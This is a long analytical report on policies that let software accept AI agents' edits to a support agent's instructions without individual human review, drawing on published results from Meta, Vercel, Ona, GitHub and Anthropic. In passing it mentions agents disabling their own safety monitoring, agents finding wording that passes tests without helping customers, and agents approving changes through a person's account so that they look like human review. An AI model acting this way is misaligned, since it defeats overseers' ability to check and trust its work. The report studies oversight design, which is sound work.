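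Maya can add a separate set of impostor cases and reject any edit that fails even one, however many wins it has elsewhere. If she mixed them into the 400 instead, the 1% cap would allow an edit to break three. Passing the whole set is still weak evidence, because an edit that let through 5% of impostors would have almost a 5% chance of passing 60 such cases without a failure. No practical number of cases would justify letting the executor accept the removal of the identity check itself, so that exclusion has to stay.

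To protect safeguards that Maya has not thought to exclude, a model could compare the old and new files. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses such a check. The model scores the new text from 0 to 1, separately, on whether it keeps the useful rules in the old text and on whether the added advice applies beyond the cases that prompted it. Both scores must be at least 0.5.

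This check could catch an edit that deletes a warning no test case covers. But it relies on a model's assessment of the text, and a score of 0.5 has no known error rate, whereas *SAGE* counts what the agent gets right and wrong. Maya should therefore let the reading model block an edit that has passed the test, as the reviewing model at Meta can, but never let it approve one that has failed.

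## What has happened where changes are accepted without individual review?

Maya has no record yet of how unreviewed edits turn out, but several companies have published such records. Each company describes its own practice, and the records concern code, where a fault is more likely to cause a crash than in a skill file. Meta's record is by far the largest.

### How RADAR handles a change

RADAR takes a change through six steps:

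1. **Classify the source.** RADAR separates people's changes from automated ones, and sorts the automated ones by whether they come from a fixed program, a program that uses a language model, or a task template.
2. **Apply the exclusions.** Open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting law and code that needs additional reviews all go to people.
3. **Check the risk score.** The score ranks changes by how likely they are to cause a production incident. A threshold at the 20th percentile admits only the safest 20%.
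4. **Have a language model review the code.** Any risk signal sends the change to a person.
5. **Run deterministic checks.** Adams and colleagues say little about these. One requirement for people's changes is an acceptable result from the automated tests.
6. **Wait.** An approved automated change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

Changes from fixed programs skip steps 3 and 4. One organisation within Meta has relaxed its risk threshold for automated changes so far that the risk score hardly matters, and the outcome depends on the language model's verdict.

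A task template, which Meta calls a runbook, is a stored prompt for one kind of job, such as removing dead code. RADAR evaluates each template on its own record. Over the previous 60 days, the template must have caused no production incidents, people must seldom have reverted (undone) or rejected its changes, and enough of its changes must have merged for a meaningful record. Daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes, with higher limits for templates with strong records. By default, only the safest 20% of a template's changes qualify, but Meta raises this to 50% for templates it trusts. A denylist permanently blocks templates that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes templates with words such as "test" in their names so that agents do not alter the testing system unsupervised, which is the same reason Maya excludes her test set.

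A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A template that has merged 200 changes without an incident could still have a true incident rate of about 1.5%, using the usual 95% bound. At 2,000 changes a day, that would be 30 incidents a day, so it is important to start with a low limit and raise it slowly. Maya could keep a similar record for each agent that proposes changes, but it would take a long time to become informative. Even if all 40 promotions under her policy went well, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%.

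RADAR treats people's changes more strictly. By default, authors can merge only the safest 5% of changes before review, and only if they have an eligible job and belong to a team with on-call duties. A colleague reviews the change afterwards, unless it also passes a stricter set of checks.

### RADAR's results

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and its daily volume has passed 25,000. According to Adams and colleagues, engineers revert changes merged by RADAR at a third of the rate for other changes, and those changes cause production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These differences are too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but selection could explain them, since the changes RADAR merges may have been less risky to begin with.

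RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. If a risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, as in the earlier example, the flagged changes cause incidents at six times the average rate (60/10) and the rest at 0.44 times the average (40/90). The rates differ by a factor of 13.5 before anyone has decided how to review either group, and RADAR's exclusions and model review probably widen the gap. The ratio of a fiftieth is therefore good evidence that Meta can pick out safe changes, but not that those changes were as safe without human review as they would have been with it.

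The ratios also use an odd denominator. Adams and colleagues divide reverts and incidents by all the changes RADAR reviewed, although it merged only 62% of them. If every revert and incident came from a change that RADAR merged, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times higher. The revert rate would then be just over half that of other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first. The incident figure would still be impressive, but the revert figure much less so. The paper gives only ratios, so we don't know how many incidents there were.

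In a footnote, Adams and colleagues write that experts examined all the incidents and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, it is the paper's most direct evidence that skipping review did no harm, although it rests on the judgement of Meta's own experts about an unknown number of incidents. But the sentence could mean only that no reviewer did catch them, which would be almost no evidence either way.

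Meta later relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. But the paper gives no approval, revert or incident rates from before the switch, and its safety ratios pool all the changes, so they could have looked excellent even if incidents had doubled afterwards. Meta did not randomise the switch, so other changes to the rules or models could have affected the results.

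The paper reports an "over 330%" reduction in the median time to close a change, which cannot be literally true because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. If it means that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, the reduction is about 77%. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. They say that their safety figures are not causal estimates, and that it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused an incident. They also note that Meta has unusually extensive automated testing and releases its code gradually, so other companies may get different results. Incidents and reverts can be miscounted, because engineers sometimes fix a fault without declaring an incident and sometimes revert a harmless change as a precaution. Miscounting would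 be worse for Maya, because a wrong sentence about late parcels wouldn't crash anything and could mislead customers for weeks without causing a rollback.

### Vercel's comparison

Vercel, a web-hosting company, has published a closer comparison, between low-risk changes with and without human review. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a code repository that receives over 400 pull requests (proposed changes, or PRs) a week. A language model labels each change as high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure should count as high risk, and changes to styling, tests and documentation as low. An agent approves the low-risk ones, though engineers can still ask a colleague to review them.

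Fixed rules override the model in some cases. A person must review any change to 100 or more files and any change to a protected path, and new contributors never get automatic approval. The model labels only 92% of security changes as high risk, so about one in 12 could skip review unless a fixed rule stops it. Maya's exclusions by file name don't miss changes to the files she lists.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. The model first labelled changes without affecting them, then began posting its reasons so that engineers could challenge them. In the third phase, Vercel used the labels to decide which changes needed review. Vercel had agreed beforehand to stop if the revert rate or the number of deployment rollbacks exceeded three times its normal level, or if engineers turned against the system.

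The limit on reverts was loose, at 5.1%, or three times the normal rate of 1.7%. If that limit covered the whole repository, 58% of changes skipped review, and the rest kept to the normal rate, the revert rate for unreviewed changes could have reached about 7.6% before the experiment ended. Vercel also had a 1% safety threshold for unreviewed changes, which would have made a better stopping rule.

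Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that colleagues reviewed. Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference. That is fair, but the experiment could have detected only a large difference. By Vercel's calculation, zero reverts in 671 changes is compatible with a true revert rate of up to 0.6%, which is higher than the 0.39% in the reviewed group. The result also does not show that unreviewed changes were safer, because if both groups had the same underlying rate, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

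Engineers also chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, presumably the ones they were less sure about. If so, review may have made a riskier group as safe as the rest. The headline figure of 58% must cover a different period from these results, because only 57% of the low-risk changes in the comparison skipped review, which is too few to make up 58% of all changes.

A fair test would decide at random which low-risk changes a person reviews. A company would need about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a revert rate of 0.4% from one of 0.8% at the usual 5% significance level. Vercel's repository would take more than six months to supply enough changes for both groups, whereas Meta could probably do so within days. Maya has only 40 promotions, too few for such a comparison, so she has to rely on the tests and trials of each edit.

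Before Vercel's experiment, human reviewers gave more than half of their approvals without a comment, and 18% within five minutes. Afterwards, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. This is the main benefit delegation is supposed to bring, since people who review fewer trivial changes have more time for the dangerous ones.

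Reviewers could now see a warning that the change was high risk, which may have prompted them to look for security problems, so time may not be the whole explanation. Hasty approvals of high-risk changes fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%. The only rollback linked to an incident also involved a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

Phamous and colleagues first say that an agent "reviews and merges" the low-risk changes, but later say that the agent approves them and engineers merge them "when the work is done". So the agent probably approves the changes, and an engineer decides when to merge them.

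### Faster approval at Ona

Ona, a company that sells coding agents, has a simpler policy. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, lists six conditions for approval without a human reviewer. The change must have fewer than 1,000 lines and must not touch:

- database migrations, which alter how a database is organised;
- protobuf files, which define the data that programs exchange;
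- infrastructure or the configuration of automated tests;
- authentication or authorisation;
- audit logs or monitoring.

An AI agent checks these conditions and reviews the code. Engineers cannot classify their own changes as low-risk, because they would have an incentive to avoid the queue. Ona wrote the policy after spending two weeks identifying the changes where human reviewers added nothing but approval. Maya could review her team's past decisions in the same way before choosing her scope.

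At Ona, a person always performs the merge, and Stark calls this the system's "trust anchor". But that person is often the author, who receives approval within minutes and merges immediately. The merge records a person's name, but doesn't show that anyone besides the author has read the change.

Stark compares the four weeks before the policy began with the four weeks after. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the median lead time fell from 4.1 hours to 1.1. Engineers merged 4,149 changes, up from 1,316, with a team of almost the same size. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, so the policy may not account for all of the improvement. Engineers also began writing smaller changes, which were more likely to qualify, so some of the increase in merged changes may be the same work split into more pieces. The account is good evidence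 that approvals were a bottleneck, but it gives no revert or incident rates, so it is not good evidence that the unreviewed changes were safe.

In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports that Customer.io, which makes marketing software, had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes, while the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. That result is compatible with a true incident rate of up to about 0.6%, or one in every 170 changes.

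### Approval as a product

Companies no longer have to build such systems themselves. The newer tools approve lasting changes to code, unlike OpenAI's Auto-review, which decides on single actions.

PyTorch, an open-source library for machine learning, planned a public version of RADAR in May 2026. PyTorch (2026) describes the approvals from Meta's internal version as good but gives no figures. The plan is cautious, since only maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the files in question would get automatic approval for their own changes to those files. PyTorch does not accept unreviewed AI-written code into its main repository, and expects authors to read every line they submit. The software would therefore replace a second reader, but the author would still be expected to read the code. According to PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026), the final step is for a person to post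 a command that tells a bot to merge.

GitHub, the website where many software teams store and review code, gave its Copilot assistant a similar power in September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that Copilot's approval can count towards the approvals a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. If the author adds anything after Copilot approves, the approval lapses. This has the same purpose as Maya's rule that evidence applies to one exact revision.

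A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. Together, the two features may let Copilot approve its own code, although neither announcement says so. Approving a change on GitHub is separate from merging it. A person can merge the change by hand or have GitHub merge it automatically once it meets all the requirements, in which case an approval can be the last decision about it.

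In November 2026, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of three agents. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), Code Review looks for faults, PR Steward repairs them, and Claude Approvals decides whether a change still needs a person. Anthropic designed PR Steward not to approve or merge anything, so that the agent that edits a change does not also accept it.

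Claude Approvals follows a policy file that the team keeps with its code. Each rule lists some paths, the number of people who must approve changes to them, and whether Claude may approve. If several rules match a change, the strictest one applies. The software reads the policy from the repository's main version, so a change that loosens the policy has no effect until somebody merges it. A team can begin in "observe mode", where the software reports its decisions without enforcing them.

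The settings leave several ways for a change to merge unread. *Claude Approvals*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, warns that if a rule requires one person, that person can be the author. If it requires nobody, a bot's change can merge without anyone having looked at it. Allowing Claude to approve changes does not start a review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change unless the team makes a review a condition of approval. The policy also cannot take test results into account, so the team has to require those separately on GitHub.

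Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, objects that the permissive version of the starter policy does not protect the files that steer a team's agents. This gap is serious because an agent could change the instructions that it and other agents follow. For Maya, those files are the whole system, so she needs exclusions within them. Mawer also recommends letting a classifier add human reviewers but never remove them. Vercel's classifier does remove them, and the 92% figure for security changes shows the risk.

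No comparable results exist yet for Claude Approvals. Anthropic's announcement cites the Claude Code team's merge and revert figures, but these cover June to September, before the product's release. Wang says the team aims for the least human review time that does not raise reverts or incidents. The team could therefore keep reducing review even if doing so caused harm, as long as the harm did not appear in either count.

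When one company's model both writes and reviews code, it may also miss the same bugs in both steps. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) had a different model review 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and that model found a serious bug in 29 of them (57%). These are one developer's logs, not a controlled study, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. Still, the rate is high enough that Maya should consider using a different company's model for any review of her agents' edits.

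### How close these systems come to a signed policy

All of these systems apply rules that somebody set in advance, as delegated promotion requires. They differ in who is responsible for the rules and how restrictive the rules are.

| System | Who answers for the rules | Limit on the total | End date | Who merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Each organisation within Meta, with no named signer | Daily limits per template only | None described | Software for automated changes, the author for others |
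| Copilot approvals | Administrators | None described | None described | A person, or GitHub automatically |
| Claude Approvals | Whoever merges the policy file | None in the example policy | None in the example policy | A person, or GitHub automatically |
| Vercel | No named signer | None described | None, as Vercel calls the system permanent | Probably an engineer |
| Ona | The Head of Product Design and Engineering | None described | None described | An engineer |

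Ona comes closest to having a signer, because its Head of Product Design and Engineering must approve any change to the criteria or to the reviewing agent's prompt. Replacing the AI model also counts as a change to the policy. However, the record of each accepted change names the engineer who merged it. At Vercel, the head of governance, risk and compliance helped design the rules, but Phamous and colleagues do not say who authorised them.

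Claude Approvals most resembles Maya's policy in form, since it is a written file that software applies to named paths. The file's history normally shows who merged it. This is a weaker record than a signature because it does not establish that the person had authority to delegate. Anyone who can merge the file into the main version can turn the system on, and an owner of the company's Claude account can turn it off everywhere. A company that wants a real signer would have to restrict who can change the file.

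RADAR has the most developed limits, and Meta can pause any kind of automation that causes an incident. But RADAR's daily limits apply to each template separately, so thirteen templates at 2,000 changes a day could merge 26,000 in total, about as many changes as RADAR reviews on its busiest days. None of the five systems has a combined limit like Maya's, which allows all her trials together to reach at most 5% of conversations.

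No system in the table has a stated expiry date. RADAR's 60-day window partly substitutes for one, because a template with a bad recent record automatically loses its eligibility. But the window tests only the templates, so if the threshold is too loose, it stays in force until someone at Meta changes it.

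## How should the policy be written, watched and withdrawn?

A promotion policy saves review time only if its rules settle cases without human review, and one experiment suggests that people are reluctant to write such rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for what the person had asked for. The other seven overreached, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

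Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to a group of 44 people. In the third, the remaining 35 people began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

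| | Approving every action | Model refers some actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than letting the model choose which actions to refer. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests, but the 13 seconds they saved compared with requiring approval for every action could easily be due to chance.

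The weak protection came mostly from "ask", which people chose for 114 of the 140 rules and which left the decision until the action came up. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under standing rules, people had approved 133 by hand, and "allow" rules let through only 15. Reading private information is the clearest example. Both actions of that kind overreached, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking any acceptable action. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", and they approved 32 of the 46 requests they received.

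People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, against 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Part of this gap is due to selection, because people who chose "never" got no request to refuse. But even if every "never" counts as a refusal and every "allow" as an approval, the standing-rules group still approved 60%. Yan cannot say why, but perhaps people who had just written rules assumed the rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases. All three groups reported feeling in control, so a signer's confidence in a policy is poor evidence that it works.

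Yan assigned some later participants only to the standing-rules group, so the assignment was not fully random. The original random sample had just 16 people in that group, but it showed a slightly larger gap, 25 points.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Maya. The participants were not experts, had nothing at stake and wrote four very broad rules for a single imaginary day. None of them judged code or edits to a prompt. Maya knows her system, has a record of past edits and can write much narrower rules. Still, the experiment shows that someone can fill in a whole policy and delegate almost nothing, because a rule delegates a decision only if it settles the case in advance. The designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment does not show that writing rules makes people careless.

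### Rules that settle cases

Escalation is Maya's version of "ask". If her executor escalates nine proposals in ten, her team still has to review nearly all of its old queue, and tired teammates may approve edits that Maya would have ruled out.

Yan recommends narrower rules that name a recipient, an amount, a purpose or a type of data. Maya can do the same by naming amounts, places and exclusions:

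| Vague rule | What it leaves open | Decisive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small wording changes can go in | How small, and in which files? | The executor may accept an edit that changes up to 40 words in one skill file |
| Don't affect too many customers | How many, and for how long? | An edit may reach at most 2% of conversations in its first 24 hours |
| Be careful with money | Who has to be careful, and about what? | A person decides on edits to the refund files, or to any line containing "refund", "credit", "compensation", "money back" or a currency sign |
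| Keep the security checks | Which sentences are they? | The executor rejects any edit that alters either of the two identity-check instructions |

Software can apply each decisive rule without guessing what Maya meant. The rule can still be wrong, since an edit of 40 words can do a lot of damage. But a limit of 40 words, unlike "small", is specific enough for people to usefully dispute before the policy takes effect.

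So far, Maya's exclusions have only sent proposals to a person, but the identity-check rule adds the option of rejecting them outright. She would do better to have the executor do this for a few kinds of edit, as "never" would have done for private information in Yan's experiment. Her agents have no good reason to propose changes to the executor, the policy or the identity checks, and a person can write any that are needed. Edits about refunds should still go to a person, because many of them will be useful. Outright rejection can also block useful actions, and "never" rules in the experiment blocked 11 that people needed.

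An explicit list also leaves agents less room to infer permission. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Before signing, Maya can count how many cases her draft decides without sending them to a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does this for a policy on purchases, payments and similar actions. It combines seven kinds of action with six values and two sources of instruction, the user or text the agent has retrieved. Of the 84 combinations, the policy allows 7, refuses 35 and sends 42 to a person, so it decides half. Counting combinations is a quick way to find gaps, but it gives one that comes up once a year the same weight as one that comes up every hour. Maya has real edits, so she can get a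 better measure by counting those instead.

### Trying the policy without effect

The executor applies fixed rules, so an auditor can reproduce any past decision from the record, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out. For the same reason, Maya can run a new policy on edits her team decided before the policy existed.

Suppose the team has decided on 200 edits by hand, and the replay gives these results:

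| | Policy would accept | Policy would escalate or reject |
|---|---|---|
| Team accepted | 88 | 62 |
| Team rejected or rewrote | 4 | 46 |

The policy would have accepted 92 of the 200 edits, or 46%. Maya should read the four of these that her team turned down, since each points to either a missing exclusion or a mistake by the team. At that rate, 40 promotions would include about two edits that a colleague would have stopped. Her team accepted the 62 edits in the top right-hand corner, but the policy would not have. If 15 of them failed only because "credit" also appears in "credit card", she can fix the word list.

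A replay can make the policy look better than it is. If Maya keeps adjusting the rules until the table looks perfect, she has fitted them to those 200 edits, much as an agent can fit a prompt to its test cases. To avoid this, she can adjust the rules on half of the edits and check them once on the other half. The 400 test cases must not include the conversations that prompted the old edits, because including them would make those edits look better than they were. The executor also has to process the edits in date order, or the weekly limit will stop the wrong ones.

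After the replay, Maya can let the executor process new proposals for a few weeks without the power to publish. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a similar "retrospective mode", in which software checks the logs afterwards and can raise an alarm but cannot prevent an action. The paper treats this mode as a weak substitute for prevention, but it is safe for a trial because the software cannot intervene. Vercel started this way, and Claude Approvals offers the same option. Maya's teammates should decide on each proposal before they see the executor's answer. Otherwise some of them will simply agree with it, and the comparison won't show whether they would have made the same decision on their own.

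Neither method tests what happens when accepted edits build on each other, because during the trial the team still decides what the files contain. Maya might therefore allow only three promotions a week during the policy's first term.

### Auditing accepted edits

Once the policy is live, somebody should read a random sample of the edits it has let through. If a fraction f of all accepted edits is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen edits are all sound is

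(1 − f)^n.

With f = 5% and n = 60, this is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So if 5% or more of the edits were faulty, a sample of 60 would rarely come out clean. An auditor who finds no faults in 60 edits can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 5%. As a shortcut, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean samples. Lower rates need far more reading:

| Clean samples | Fault rate is below about | Reading time at 12 minutes each | Time for Maya's policy to produce them |
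|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 12 hours | 6 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 60 hours | 30 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600 hours | Nearly 6 years |

Showing that fewer than one in a thousand changes is faulty takes 3,000 samples. Meta's RADAR reviews several times that many changes on a busy day. Maya's policy promotes ten a week, so reaching 3,000 would take almost six years, and her system won't be recognisably the same by then. No audit of her edits can show a fault rate that low, so she has to keep the caps on reach however good the record looks.

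She can at least audit each term thoroughly by reading 20 of the 40 edits, which takes four hours. If all 20 are sound, she can conclude with the same level of confidence that at most four of the other 20 are faulty.

Maya could also check a random sample of the 50,000 conversations the support agent has each day. This works for a specific, serious fault, such as giving out an address without checking who is asking. If 3,000 random conversations contain no example, the fault probably affects fewer than 50 conversations a day. Sampling works less well for ordinary mistakes. The agent failed a quarter of the test cases when Maya's policy began, so any large sample would contain some mistakes, and she couldn't tell from a wrong answer which edit had caused it.

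The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every fault. If the auditor notices only half of them, 60 clean readings put the limit at about 10% instead of 5%. Maya can measure the auditor's detection rate by mixing a few deliberately bad edits into the pile, without publishing them, and counting how many the auditor finds. The sample must also be random, and software should draw it after promotion so that the proposing agents cannot know which edits the auditor will read. One fault among 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%, which is not alarming in itself, but the kind of fault may matter more than the number.

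### Why the policy should expire

An audit describes the edits that particular agents wrote for a particular version of the files. Bucci and colleagues observe that permissions without an end date pile up and outlast the conditions that justified them. They regard a fixed term as a practical precaution that limits how long an outdated permission can do harm. Even with a fixed term, a permission must be withdrawn as soon as the reason for it has gone.

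Maya's reasons for signing go out of date in several ways. By the end of the term, up to 40 edits have changed the files she had in mind. Customers ask about new products and delivery companies, so the test cases represent their questions less and less well. The agents that propose the edits also change, and they are improving quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months for METR's tasks, which are mostly software. At that pace, it grows by about 19% during a 28-day policy and about tenfold in a year.

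The pace seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the task lengths were much less certain. The tasks do not test editing skill files. A more capable agent may well write better edits, but it may also be better at finding wording that satisfies every rule and raises the test score without helping customers. Either way, its predecessor's record is weak evidence of how it will perform.

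Models improve in jumps, when somebody replaces one with another, so the calendar is a crude guide to when a policy needs revisiting. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests storing a fingerprint of each agent's definition and requiring a new registration whenever its prompts or tools change. If Maya applied this rule to the support agent, every promotion would cancel the policy, because every promotion changes that agent's files. She should apply it to the proposing agents and to the language model behind the support agent.

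### Short terms and renewal by habit

A shorter term catches changes sooner but requires more renewals, and frequent renewals can themselves cause approval fatigue. Suppose a careful renewal takes Maya two hours to read the current files, the audit results and the list of rollbacks.

| Term | Renewals a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 52 | 104 |
| 28 days | 13 | 26 |
| 1 year | 1 | 2 |

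If Maya spent two hours renewing the policy every week, that would take 104 hours a year. Reading all 520 edits that the policy allows to be promoted in a year, at 12 minutes each, would take the same time, so she might as well review every edit. With a yearly term, she would be relying on a judgement about agents that had probably been replaced months earlier. Twenty-eight days is a reasonable compromise, provided she spends the two hours on each renewal. A company whose files and models seldom change could justify a longer term.

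The policy should lapse unless Maya renews it, because a policy that continued until she objected would stay in force after she had left the company or forgotten about it. When it lapses, proposals go to her team, so forgetting to renew it only lengthens the queue. Software must not renew it for her. Many systems automatically refresh a program's credentials, but Bucci and colleagues point out that refreshing a credential at 3 a.m. does not reauthorise the task somebody assigned at 9 a.m.

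Maya should examine an extension of the policy at least as closely as a higher limit. Another 28 days allows up to 40 more promotions, the same number she would add by doubling the weekly limit for one term. In *AESP*, the design for agents that spend money, by contrast, a person must give a face or fingerprint scan to raise a budget but can extend an expiry date with an ordinary confirmation.

She also needs to make sure the executor stops using the old version when a new one takes effect. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that decides when a financial institution's customers need additional identity checks. Using an outdated rule counts as a control failure there, even if that rule was stricter than the current one. A person must approve each new version of a policy document before the agent can use it, and the agent records which version it relied on.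 The institution accepts the resulting delay in policy changes as a deliberate control.

### When to suspend the policy

Some events should stop promotions before the term ends. Maya's policy names only one of them, two rollbacks within a week. She could add several more:

| Event | Reason to suspend |
|---|---|
| Two rollbacks within a week | Bad edits are passing the tests |
| One serious failure, such as giving a customer's address to an impostor | Waiting for another would be reckless |
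| A new language model in the support agent or a proposing agent | The test results and past record may no longer apply |
| An audit finds an edit that Maya would have excluded | The policy has a gap that other edits can pass through |
| Nobody with the power to stop the policy is reachable | A mistake could run unchecked |
| The executor cannot check for revocation or write to its log | It cannot tell whether it still has authority, or leaves no record |

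The rollback rule distinguishes fairly well between good and bad periods. With ten promotions a week, it will suspend the policy in about 6% of 28-day terms if 2% of edits need rolling back, about 30% if 5% do, and about 98% if 20% do. A false alarm means only a few days of manual review for Maya, so this many are acceptable. But the rule counts only the faults that somebody notices and reverses, which is why the list also includes audits and single serious failures.

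The policy can run while Maya is on holiday if a deputy can suspend it. If neither of them can be reached, it should stop. Bucci and colleagues say that a person's earlier instructions still hold during a temporary absence, but that authority should pass to somebody named in advance if the person does not respond at all. They also note that most systems carry on when they cannot complete a check. They accept this in emergencies, where refusing could be worse than proceeding, but none of Maya's edits is that urgent.

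### Changes already accepted

Suspension, like revocation, leaves accepted edits in place, so someone has to decide what to do with them. OpenAI may stop a developer's agent for suspicious behaviour. Its guide for affected developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor detects a problem. It tells developers to review any changes already made and not to retry the blocked work automatically.

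Rolling back everything accepted under the policy would be simple but costly. The late-delivery edit solved 12 more test cases than it lost, which corresponds to about 1,500 conversations a day. Removing it because of a fault in some other edit would bring those wrong answers back. How much evidence an edit has behind it is a better guide:

- **Proposals that have passed the checks but are not yet live** go to the team's queue.
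- **Edits still on trial** come out. They have the least evidence behind them, and removing them affects few customers, because each trial starts with at most 2% of conversations and all of them together may cover no more than 5%.
- **Edits already released to everyone** stay while the team reviews them, beginning with those that came from the same agent or changed the same file as the faulty one. If the failure was a serious one, the team rolls back that whole group first and reads it afterwards.

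Before anyone restarts the policy, the team should know why the fault got through. If a rule was too loose, Maya has to sign a corrected version, because the old one would let similar edits through again.

The policy needs a rule for trials that are unfinished when it expires. An edit that begins its trial on day 27 would normally be ready for full release on day 28 or later, when the policy may have lapsed. Full release would take the edit from 2% of conversations to all of them, so it should count as a new use of Maya's authority. Unless she has renewed the policy by then, the edit should stay at 2% until a person decides whether to release or remove it.

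## Who accepted the change, the signer or the executor?

Each time the executor promotes an edit, it logs Maya as promoter of record. Maya authorised the edit by signing the policy, and the executor accepted it by applying the policy, but no person formed an opinion of the edit itself. Someone who opens the log a year later could wrongly conclude that Maya read the edit and agreed with it. An entry that reads "approved by Maya" doesn't show that she signed only the policy and that the executor accepted the edit.

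### Five roles behind one approval

An "approved" mark can stand for the work of five different parties:

| Role | Question | When a colleague reviews by hand | The late-delivery edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Who wrote the change? | The author | An agent |
| Judge | Who judged the evidence for it? | The reviewer | The executor, by comparing the test report with the fitness floor |
| Authoriser | Whose authority allowed it in? | The reviewer | Maya, through the policy |
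| Actor | Who or what carried out the promotion? | The reviewer or the author | The executor |
| Account holder | Whose account did the actor use? | The actor's own | The executor's own |

When a colleague reviews a change by hand, the same person judges and authorises it, so a single mark omits little. When software fills some of these roles, the mark omits much more.

The promoter of record is the authoriser. The title does not mean that the person held any of the other four roles, or even read the change. The executor is the actor and, in a narrow sense, also the judge. It can check that a p of 0.004 is below 0.01, but Maya decided that 0.01 was the right limit.

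Software often leaves these roles unclear. Reflective Labs' Converge attaches a single "approver" to each promotion, so a team using it would have to decide whether that meant Maya or the executor. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) found the same problem in the public histories of 29,585 pull requests involving coding agents. Automated accounts carried out 54 of the merges. In 33 of these, a person had already reviewed the change and the software only performed the last step, so it would be wrong to count all 54 as decisions by software. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person might have set up automatic merging in advance.

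### The Bashi AI study

The opposite mistake, crediting a person with what an agent did, is harder to detect because the agent's action looks like the person's. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) measured how often this could have happened at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads confidential financial documents for lenders. Manji, the sole author, is the company's technical lead.

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of how a company protects its clients' data. To show that it controlled changes to its code, it required approval from someone other than the author. Manji was running many Claude Code sessions in parallel. None of the agents had its own GitHub account, and they opened, approved and merged changes through Manji's.

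The study covers 786 merged changes over twelve weeks. From 3 October 2026, the company consistently enforced its rule that each change to the main version of the code needed an approval from another account and a passing test, both for the exact revision merged. In the next two weeks, all 263 merges into the main version, excluding routine updates by a bot, met this standard. But for 71 of them (27%), the only qualifying approval was one that an agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji. Markers on 57 of the 71 changes showed that an agent had also worked on the change itself, so agents were involved in both the work and what looked like a second person's check of it.

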